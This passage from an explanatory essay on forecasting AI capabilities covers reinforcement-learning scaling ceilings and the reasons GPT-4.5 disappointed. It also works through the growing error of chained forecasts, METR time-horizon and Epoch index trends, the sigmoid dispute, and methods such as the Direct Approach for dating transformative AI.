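Over a fourfold range of compute, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.2 points, but one generation beyond C_mid they differ by 26. Without data from near the ceiling, a developer can't tell which curve its results follow. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion about their own runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Most of the runs had not levelled off, so they fitted straight lines and tried to estimate a ceiling for only one small model.

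*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports how real runs behaved beyond the fitted range. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the early data almost perfectly. After step 200, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems levelled off on several tests. Adding coding problems, which made up about a tenth of the second training set, changed which formula gave the better forecast. Forecasts for maths tests were reliable up to twice the fitted compute, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

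Some fits are more stable. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), removing the last 30% of a run's data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. Removing a random half of the data also barely changed the fit. This supports using the curve within a run, but it does not show that the ceiling would be the same for another model or set of problems.

### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that many ordinary choices change the ceiling. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final level. Larger batches of problems also raised it. In one recipe, running the model's last layer at higher numerical precision lifted the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The fix made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model once they had improved the rest of the recipe, so a developer can't add up the gains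 from separate experiments.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) classes the training data, the quality of the answer checker and the architecture as choices that raise the ceiling, and the design of the loss function as one that only helps a model reach it sooner. Khatri and colleagues' results do not fit this division neatly, because changing the loss function raised the ceiling considerably in their early recipe but hardly at all in their final one.

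A new base model has a larger effect. Scout reached a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, and passed that model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A new base model can also change which training settings work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on three base models, which took about 120,000 GPU-hours in total. It classes a problem as easy if one of the models solved it in 30% to 60% of attempts, and as hard if that model solved it in at most about 6%. Two standard penalties, which keep a model's answers varied and close to its original behavior, improved results on the easy problems but made training unstable on the hard ones. Problems that are hard for this year's base model may be easy for next year's, so the developer may have to change the settings as well as the estimated ceiling.

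*IsoCompute Playbook* also found that for a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems, extra attempts per problem eventually stopped helping. In one set-up, 512 attempts per problem worked as well as 2,048. The paper's explanation is that more compute can't replace new problems. A laboratory that adds harder problems may therefore exceed the old performance limit, but a curve fitted to the old problems can't predict the new limit.

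Abilities outside the training problems are even harder to predict. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 both improved at maths after reinforcement learning on the same maths problems, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. A developer who measured these side effects on one base model could have predicted a gain for the next where there was a loss, or the reverse.

Shen and colleagues offer the best evidence that a laboratory can forecast part of this. They used chess because it let them control every stage cheaply. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted

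R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the pass rate at the reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Models with lower pretraining loss almost always ended up with higher pass rates, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had read more text also improved faster.

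With such a law, a developer could use a pretraining ladder to forecast how an unbuilt base model would respond to reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained for maths, using checkpoints trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. But they kept the type of data, the fine-tuning method and the set of problems the same. They also tested the law mainly by leaving out one existing run at a time, which is little evidence that it holds for far larger models. The law covers a bigger base model made in the same way, but flagship models usually differ in more than size.

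### Why Orion disappointed

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, shows how hard it can be to tell which change made a large model fall short of expectations. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that employees who had tried Orion found the improvement over GPT-4 much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that some researchers thought it was not reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the model had not met OpenAI's hopes. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

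OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the company's own tests, the model solved 36.7% of the problems from a 2024 maths competition. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, solved 9.3%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87.3%.

One explanation is that people expected too much. The planned increase in compute was tenfold, compared with about seventyfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.154, ten times the compute removes 30% of the loss above its floor, and seventy times removes 48%. If the loss started at 1.89 and the floor was 1.69, a tenfold increase would lower the loss to 1.83, a drop of about 3%. The loss could therefore have followed the curve exactly and users would still have seen only a modest improvement.

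Another explanation is a shortage of good data. The Information reported that OpenAI was running out of new high-quality text and had trained Orion partly on text generated by its earlier models. If that was the cause, the loss might have been higher than forecast, or it might have matched the forecast while the model's abilities fell short.

Reasoning models had also raised the standard by which new models were judged. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the reinforcement learning that had made o1 and o3-mini so good at maths, and Altman warned at the launch that it would not dominate benchmarks. By then, developers could use compute for reinforcement learning instead of more pretraining, and no series of smaller pretraining runs could have shown how well that would work.

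The smaller step and the rise of reasoning models could explain most of the disappointment with GPT-4.5, although they do not rule out a problem with the data. OpenAI published no loss forecast with the model. A forecast published before the run would have helped to separate these explanations. If GPT-4.5 had missed it, the likely cause would have been the curve or the data. Even if the forecast had been correct, researchers would still have needed to find out how the new data changed the relationship between loss and ability.

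### Fitting a new ladder for each recipe

When laboratories change the recipe, they can run a new ladder and refit the curve instead of relying on the old one. Marin did this successfully when it moved to mixture-of-experts models. The changes described here do not make such a forecast unreliable for the next model, as long as the developer settles on the new recipe before running the ladder.

Running a new ladder for each recipe does not let a laboratory forecast further ahead. Suppose it settles on a recipe in 2027, runs a ladder and forecasts a model for 2028. In 2029 it adopts a better recipe, runs another ladder and forecasts a model for 2030. Both forecasts may be excellent, but the second reaches only about as far beyond its own experiments as the first did. To forecast the 2030 model in 2027, the laboratory would have needed the floor, coefficient and exponent of the scaling law for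 a recipe that nobody had written down. Forecasts for reinforcement learning have to wait longer, because the laboratory needs the new base model before it can start the run that supplies the data.

A laboratory could forecast further ahead by keeping the same recipe for two generations, but it would have to give up improvements like Marin's, and its competitors probably wouldn't do the same. Even then, uncertainty about the floor would make the second generation much harder to forecast than the first.

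An old ladder still gives a lower bound on the next model's performance. If a new recipe turns out badly, the laboratory can go back to the old one, so the next model's loss should be no worse than the old curve predicts. This works only while the laboratory has enough suitable text to continue the old recipe, and it applies more to loss than to any particular ability. The old ladder gives no upper limit on what a new recipe might achieve. To estimate that, a forecaster has to assume a rate at which researchers will keep finding improvements. No ladder can measure that rate, so the evidence for it comes from past inventions.

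## What happens when forecasts are chained over several generations?

A chained forecast starts from an earlier forecast, so most of it concerns training recipes that nobody has written yet. Its error grows with each generation, but more slowly than the number of generations it covers. If progress is fairly smooth, the typical error one model ahead is about a third of the average improvement from one flagship model to its successor, regardless of compute. Four models ahead, the error is nearly as large as that average improvement. Recent forecasts of AI progress have included both overestimates and underestimates.

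### Extending one curve and chaining several

A developer who extends a single scaling law keeps the recipe fixed and increases only the compute, so the main risks are errors in the floor and the exponent. A developer who chains forecasts uses a ladder to forecast the next model, then assumes that researchers will improve the recipe for each later model about as much as they did last time. Experiments support only the forecast for the next model.

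A developer building a chain can easily mistake a forecast for a measurement. For the five-run ladder from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, the standard error of a forecast at 10^26 FLOP was 1.9 times the noise in a single run. If the developer adds its own forecast for 10^24 FLOP to the data as if it were a sixth run, the fitted line doesn't move, because the new point lies exactly on it. But the standard error from the regression formula drops to 1.2 times the noise. The error appears to fall by 40% even though the developer has measured nothing new.

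### The error of a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error of a chained forecast should grow. They were studying technologies that get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, but the derivation also works for AI models if we measure progress on a logarithmic scale. Let y(t) be the level of progress after t steps. Each step adds an average gain μ, called the drift, and a random shock n:

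y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t+1)

The shocks are independent and have standard deviation σ. A bad shock is never undone, because the next step starts from wherever the last one ended. After g steps, progress has reached

y(t+g) = y(t) + gμ + (sum of g shocks)

The forecaster doesn't know μ, so she averages the gains from the last m steps to get an estimate μ̂, and predicts y(t) + gμ̂. Her error is the difference:

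error = g(μ − μ̂) + (sum of g shocks)

The variance of a sum of g independent shocks is gσ². The variance of an average of m past gains is σ²/m, and multiplying the average by g multiplies its variance by g². The past shocks that distort μ̂ are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

variance = σ²(g + g²/m)

The first term comes from independent shocks at each step and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The second arises because the forecaster has to estimate the drift from only a few past steps. An estimate that is slightly too high adds the same excess at every step, so this error grows in proportion to g, the number of generations ahead. The error from the shocks grows only with the square root of g, because they partly cancel.

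From GPT-2 to GPT-5 there were three steps, so take m = 3. Suppose also that σ is 0.3 of an average step.

| Steps ahead | Error from future shocks | Error from the estimated drift | Total error | Share of expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 23% |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the errors from the two sources. The two sources contribute equally three steps ahead, and beyond that the error in the estimated drift contributes more. If each step multiplies a model's time horizon by four, the typical error is a factor of 1.6 after one step and 3.6 after four steps.

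These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, they assume a σ of 0.3 of a step, which treats AI progress as at least as steady as progress in transistors, one of the most reliable trends on record. Farmer and Lafond list the average yearly improvement and its standard deviation for each technology they studied. Converted to two-year steps, their figures give a σ of 0.34 of a step for transistors, 0.60 for computer memory and 1.1 for solar panels.

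The other is that the table treats σ as known. The forecaster actually has to estimate it from the same three steps, and Farmer and Lafond show that the scaled error then follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With m = 3, the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite. If σ is known to be 0.3, the 95% range for a forecast four steps ahead is plus or minus 1.8 steps. If 0.3 is only an estimate from three steps, the range is plus or minus 3.9 steps, so a forecast of four steps of progress barely excludes zero progress.

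### The back-test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical costs. For each technology, they picked a year, estimated the drift from the five most recent annual changes in cost, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible year gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as expected at every distance, probably because the shocks were not independent and a good year tended to follow a good year. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each shock carry over into the following year, the predicted errors matched the real ones across almost the whole range. The same carry-over between AI models would raise the four-step error in our example from 0.92 to 1.12. The one-step error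 would hardly change, so a forecaster who checked only next-model forecasts would not notice the problem.

The result is encouraging for chained forecasts. The errors include cases where cost trends changed abruptly. Forecasts also improved when Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 years of history instead of 4, as expected if each technology's rate of progress is fairly stable. Over the longest horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast.

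However, they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which technologies to drop. The back-test therefore shows how large the errors are when a technology keeps improving, but gives little evidence about the chance that it stops.

### Multiplying the odds

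A long chain of forecasts is also less likely to hold because the probabilities multiply. If each forecast independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that three in a row are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Once the first has come true, the chance for the whole chain rises to 64%, even if nobody has learned anything about the other two.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the forecasts succeed or fail independently. If one hidden assumption decides all three, the chance of getting all three right is 80%. If at most one forecast can fail, the chance is 40%. So 80% confidence in each step is compatible with anything from 40% to 80% for the chain.

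When a forecaster is unsure how reliable her method is, a correct forecast at one step also makes the next more likely to be correct. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the method is good and right 95% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is poor and right 57.5% of the time. The first forecast then has an 80% chance of being right, and if it is right, the second has an 84% chance. Before any of the outcomes are known, the chance that the first three forecasts will all be right is 59%.

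More seriously, the argument counts a chain as broken after one miss, even though a later error may cancel the earlier one. In the random-walk example, if the drift is known, a single step lands within 0.38 of its expected size 80% of the time, and all three steps do so only 51% of the time. But total progress after three steps is within three times that margin 97% of the time, or 88% if the forecaster had to estimate the drift from three past steps. Multiplying the probabilities makes sense when each step depends on the last one succeeding, for example if a company needs the revenue from one model to pay for the next. Someone who only wants to forecast total progress after three models should add up the errors instead.

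Correlated errors also limit how much a second forecasting method can help. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, under which costs fall steadily over time, with Wright's law, under which they fall as cumulative production grows. The two methods' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size, so methods fitted to the same history can agree closely and both be wrong.

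### Trends that outlast their recipes

The best argument for chaining forecasts is that a trend can continue after any one method stops improving. When one does, researchers have a strong reason to find another, and the combined trend can be smoother than the progress of each method. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which kept rising through three or four technologies, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, even though each improved for a while and then reached its limit.

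An engineer in the propeller era could not have designed a ramjet, but could still have forecast aircraft speeds fairly well by extending the trend in the airspeed record. A laboratory is in the same position when its scaling experiments can't measure the effect of next year's training recipe. But this kind of forecast fails if the trend stops, as it did for airspeed at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

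Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about AI, but their mathematics explains how such a trend can last. They model overall ability as a product of S-shaped curves, one for each method:

f(t) = S(t − a) · S(t − 2a) · … · S(t − ka)

S rises from 0 to 1, k is the number of methods, and a is the time between the midpoints of successive curves. The growth rate of f is the sum of 1 − S over all the methods. A method that has barely started adds about 1, and an exhausted method adds about 0, so the growth rate is roughly the number of methods with most of their improvement still ahead. With a fixed list of methods, the growth rate falls by one each time a method matures, and growth stops after the last one does. If researchers add a new method whenever an old one matures, growth stays exponential indefinitely.

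Extending an aggregate trend therefore assumes that the supply of new methods will not decline. This is a weaker assumption than a prediction of what those methods will be, and past data can support it.

### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of the aggregate trend, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Its recent record favors the optimists about long-range forecasting. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 and found that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so that rate gives a forecast of about 166 for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167.

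That is an excellent forecast, although nobody registered it in advance and it covers little more than a year. The ECI also rose steadily before April 2024, but the same study found that progress was only about half as fast then. A forecaster who extended the older rate from that date would now be about 17 points too low, which is more than a year of progress at the new rate.

### METR's doubling times

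The same difficulty is greater for METR's time horizon, because small differences in the growth rate compound. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the best models' horizon at a 50% success rate, each from a fit that starts in a different year. The table uses each doubling time to project the horizon forward from the 320 minutes that METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

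| Models included | Doubling time | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 250 hours, about six working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 1,770 hours, almost a working year |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 28,000 hours, about 14 working years |

The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of about 5 after one year and about 110 after three. This divergence comes from the drift term of the random-walk formula, and a forecaster can't remove it by measuring the latest model more carefully.

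New results separate the three rates slowly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 197 days later. Extending the three rates over that period gives about 7, 10 and 17 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, between the two faster rates. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private, the estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, which matches the slowest rate. (The comparison is rough, because between the two estimates METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%.)

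An error in the latest model's level matters less over the long run. The drop from 12 hours to 7 equals about three-quarters of a doubling, or two to five months of progress, depending on the rate. A forecast that starts that much too high stays two to five months ahead of actual progress, whether it covers one year or three.

The choice of tasks affects the trend's slope as well as its level. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over three years, that difference raises the forecast more than threefold.

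Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple may be harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AI models. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which could have made the trend since 2024 look too fast.

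There is some evidence against this worry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. The rise from there to GPT-5's 214 minutes in August is also a doubling every 89 days. But two models with wide error margins are too little evidence to rule the worry out, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential so far.

### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

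The trends above are mostly fitted to past results. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, would do on three benchmarks in January 2026.

Pimpale and colleagues used the two-step method with an Elo score in place of the loss, and predicted that score from a model's release date. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, and here it reflects which chatbot's answers people prefer. When they back-tested six methods on 38 models, this one had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 19.7 points when they used training compute instead of the release date. That supports the case for aggregate trends, since a release date reflects better recipes as well as more compute. But some of the test periods lasted only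 two months.

They made one forecast for agents with simple software and another for the best agents available. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results for the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, simple agents | Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
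|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The largest miss was on RE-Bench, where the best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61. The forecast implied a gain of 0.12, but the actual gain was more than four times that. Part of this gap should not count against the forecast, which was for simple agents. The result also covers only five of the seven problems.

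A change in training methods probably explains some of the rest. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their curves to models that predated reasoning models, and warned that the new training methods might bring faster progress. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached that level about a year earlier than expected. The date fell within the interval, but the interval spanned almost eight years, so this is weak evidence of accuracy and the forecast was not much use for planning.

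The survey of several hundred people was more accurate than the statistical model on RE-Bench, but both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Averaging them would have helped little on those two benchmarks because their errors were in the same direction, as the errors of Moore's law and Wright's law tend to be.

Other forecasts from the period were also too high in some areas and too low in others. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The survey's respondents, who were forecasting only one year ahead, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One respondent wrote on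 the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

### The sigmoid dispute

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as exponential growth does. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

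A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the fitted ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that, at 289 minutes, though with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268. That model is not among the 15 in the paper. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released after the analysis also exceeded the curve. METR added Opus 4.6 11 days after the date on the paper and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

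The sigmoid had the same weakness as a reinforcement-learning curve fitted too early, since data from before the slowdown can't determine the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects such fits for this reason. The fitting method added to the problem because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counted 400 times as much as a 10% error on a six-minute horizon. A few models from 2025 therefore determined most of the curve. The sigmoid's average squared error was far lower than that of METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

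They also had a second forecasting model, which multiplies one sigmoid for base models by another for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. It did not fail in the same way. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only afterwards, so an AI model released in February could not test the plateau. Later AI models may not test it well either, because METR has warned since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

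Ge and colleagues wrote that they did not intend a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their curve failed, but their main point still holds. Data alone can't rule out a plateau, and avoiding one depends on researchers finding another advance as large as reasoning.

Astral Codex Ten replies that people who predict a plateau usually do so too early. Forecasters have repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and the United Nations has repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten, while both trends carried on. The post picked these examples because they were embarrassing, so they don't show how often plateau forecasts fail. For someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes, it proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it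 lasts at least s more is

T / (T + s)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, then T = 7 and the trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. Under this rule, the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end in the next year, whereas multiplying by the same 80% at every step assumes that the risk stays constant.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. Astral Codex Ten measures from the last time the trend changed shape, so 2019 is too early a starting point. Progress on the ECI sped up in April 2024, and METR's 89-day doubling time covers only models released since the start of that year. Under Lindy's law, a trend two and a half years old has a 45% chance of lasting another three years, but the law doesn't predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or another acceleration.

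## Why does a good forecast of the next model not give a date for transformative AI?

Turning a forecast of the next model into a date for transformative AI requires knowing how good a model must be to count as transformative. Nobody knows this, so even a perfect forecast of the next model would leave most of the uncertainty about the date in place.

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and AGI usually means AI that can do most human cognitive work. An argument from a reliable scaling curve to a date for either has five premises:

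1. The next model is predictable.
2. So are the models after it.
3. Some level of the measured quantity amounts to transformative AI.
4. The forecaster knows that level.
5. The money, chips, power and data needed to reach it arrive on schedule.

Scaling experiments support the first premise, at least for loss about one generation ahead. The second rests mainly on past trends, because the recipes for later models don't exist yet. No scaling experiment tests the other three premises. A laboratory could correctly predict the loss of every model it trains for ten years without knowing which one would transform the economy.

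### Does any score mark the point?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that no scaling law governs the new abilities users care about. They also thought scaling might be near its end, which has held up less well. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. The article also describes prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubt that larger language models alone will ever reach human level. If they are right, no model on the present curve will be transformative, however far developers extend it.

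Measures of ability come closer to what matters than loss does, but they don't show when AI becomes transformative either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50% success rate time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, the predicted horizon was hours or days. A forecaster who wants a threshold has to choose a task length, a success rate and a kind of task, and the date depends on each choice.

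A capable model might also change the economy slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to derive the missing level from the scaling law itself, a method they called the Direct Approach. Scaling laws predict a loss, they wrote in a passage quoted by afairless (2023), in *What I Read*, but anyone who wants to forecast a level of performance must "devise a way of interpreting the cross-entropy loss of a model". (Cross-entropy loss is the pretraining loss.)

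A model whose loss reached the floor would predict human text as well as anything could. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* points out that this would take infinite compute, so the method puts human level slightly above the floor. To decide how far above, Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. *Now this is forecasting*, an outside explanation of the method, states the main assumption that if the judge can't tell the difference, the model is as competent as a person at that task. Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific research as the task because they regard AI that can do science as transformative.

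A simplified calculation shows how this gives a compute requirement. On human text, the excess loss L − E is the average evidence per token that a person wrote it and not the model, measured as the logarithm of the odds. Over K tokens, the evidence adds up to K(L − E). An ideal judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs evidence of ln 10, or 2.3. A human judge misses many clues and needs s times as much text. The model therefore passes as human if

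K(L − E) < 2.3·s

The model's excess loss has to fall below 2.3·s/K, and the scaling law converts that threshold into the compute required. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an excess loss of about 0.16, and excess loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154. The lengths and handicaps in the table are invented.

| Length of text, K | Judge's handicap, s | Excess loss required | Compute required |
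|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100 | 0.23 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | 0.023 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 | 0.0023 | 9 × 10^36 FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 | 0.00023 | 3 × 10^43 FLOP |

The top row requires less compute than GPT-4 used, while the bottom row requires about a billion billion times what GPT-4 used. Because the exponent is so small, a tenfold change in either input changes the requirement by a factor of about 3 million. Epoch AI used probability distributions for its inputs, and its *Direct Approach interactive model* describes the resulting estimates as "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

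To get a date, Epoch compares the compute requirement with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in estimating how observant human judges are would change the requirement 3-million-fold and move the date by nearly six years.

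The test may be too strict, because a model could make important discoveries while writing in a style that any reader would recognize as a machine's. Transformative AI might then arrive long before a model passes. The test may also be too lenient, because loss is an average over all tokens, and the value of a scientific paper can depend on a few of them. Nor does the test check whether a paper's result is true or whether the model could run the experiment it describes.

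The method also assumes that the scaling law holds at far more compute than any training run has used. For the 10,000-token text with a handicap of 10, the law must be extrapolated almost six generations beyond 10^25 FLOP, and raising the exponent from 0.154 to 0.175 would cut the compute required 27-fold. An error of that size is quite possible, since other researchers could not reproduce the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published.

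*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put forecasts of investment and algorithmic progress from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, into Epoch AI's model, which still gave transformative AI by 2070. The same forecasters had put the probability of that below 20%, so they probably rejected the model's assumptions about what would be enough for transformative AI. Epoch's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* expects performance to be fairly predictable over short horizons, but instead of a firm date it gives a 47% probability of transformative AI before 2043.

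Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimates the threshold from biology. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in its first 30 years. A rough estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution is 10^41. Cotra spread her probability over six anchors, including adjusted versions of these two. Her method doesn't depend on loss, but it assumes that the computation done by evolution or in a human lifetime is a guide to how much compute training an AI requires. GPT-4's training used more than 10^24 FLOP and the model was not transformative, so the unadjusted lifetime figure was too low. Both methods leave a range of many orders of magnitude, for different reasons.

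### From an uncertain threshold to an uncertain date

If transformative AI lies d points above today's best model on the ECI and the top score rises by r points a year, transformative AI will arrive in d/r years. Suppose, for illustration, that d is between 15 and 60. Fifteen points is about the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its Claude Opus 4.8, and 60 points is about three and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

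At 14 to 16 points a year, the wait for transformative AI is between 0.9 and 4.3 years. If better forecasting narrowed the rate to between 14.5 and 15.5 points a year, the wait would still be between 1.0 and 4.1 years. Almost all the uncertainty is about where the threshold lies, so predicting the next few models more accurately would barely narrow the range.

The rate could also change. The ECI rose about half as fast before April 2024 as it has since, and using AI to do AI research could make it rise faster.

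| Distance to the threshold | 7.5 points a year | 15 points a year | 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 30 points | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 60 points | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |

A distant threshold also leaves more time for growth to slow. If the index rose by 15 points a year for two years and then by 7 points a year, it would still reach a threshold 30 points away in two years, but it would take more than six to reach one 60 points away. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gives this as a reason why another year of data could leave forecasters less certain. If progress is slower than expected, forecasters shift probability to later years, when compute and research staff are likely to be growing more slowly.

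The project has tried to find a milestone with a clearer threshold. It forecasts the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project writes that nobody knows what time horizon this corresponds to, or even whether any finite one would do. It now gives more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus 1 doubles every T months, the time to reach a required uplift U* from today's U is

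t = T · log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the required uplift at 20. The formula gives 21 months, or about May 2028. If the required uplift were 40, the date would be only 5 months later, so uncertainty about the threshold matters much less here.

However, today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date from 21 months away to 33. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog also objected that speeding up human programmers does not show that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI will take over the work gradually, so uplift is a fair guide to how much remains. Even with a date for automated coding, a forecaster still has to estimate how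 long it would take to get from there to AI that transforms the economy.

### Money, power and data

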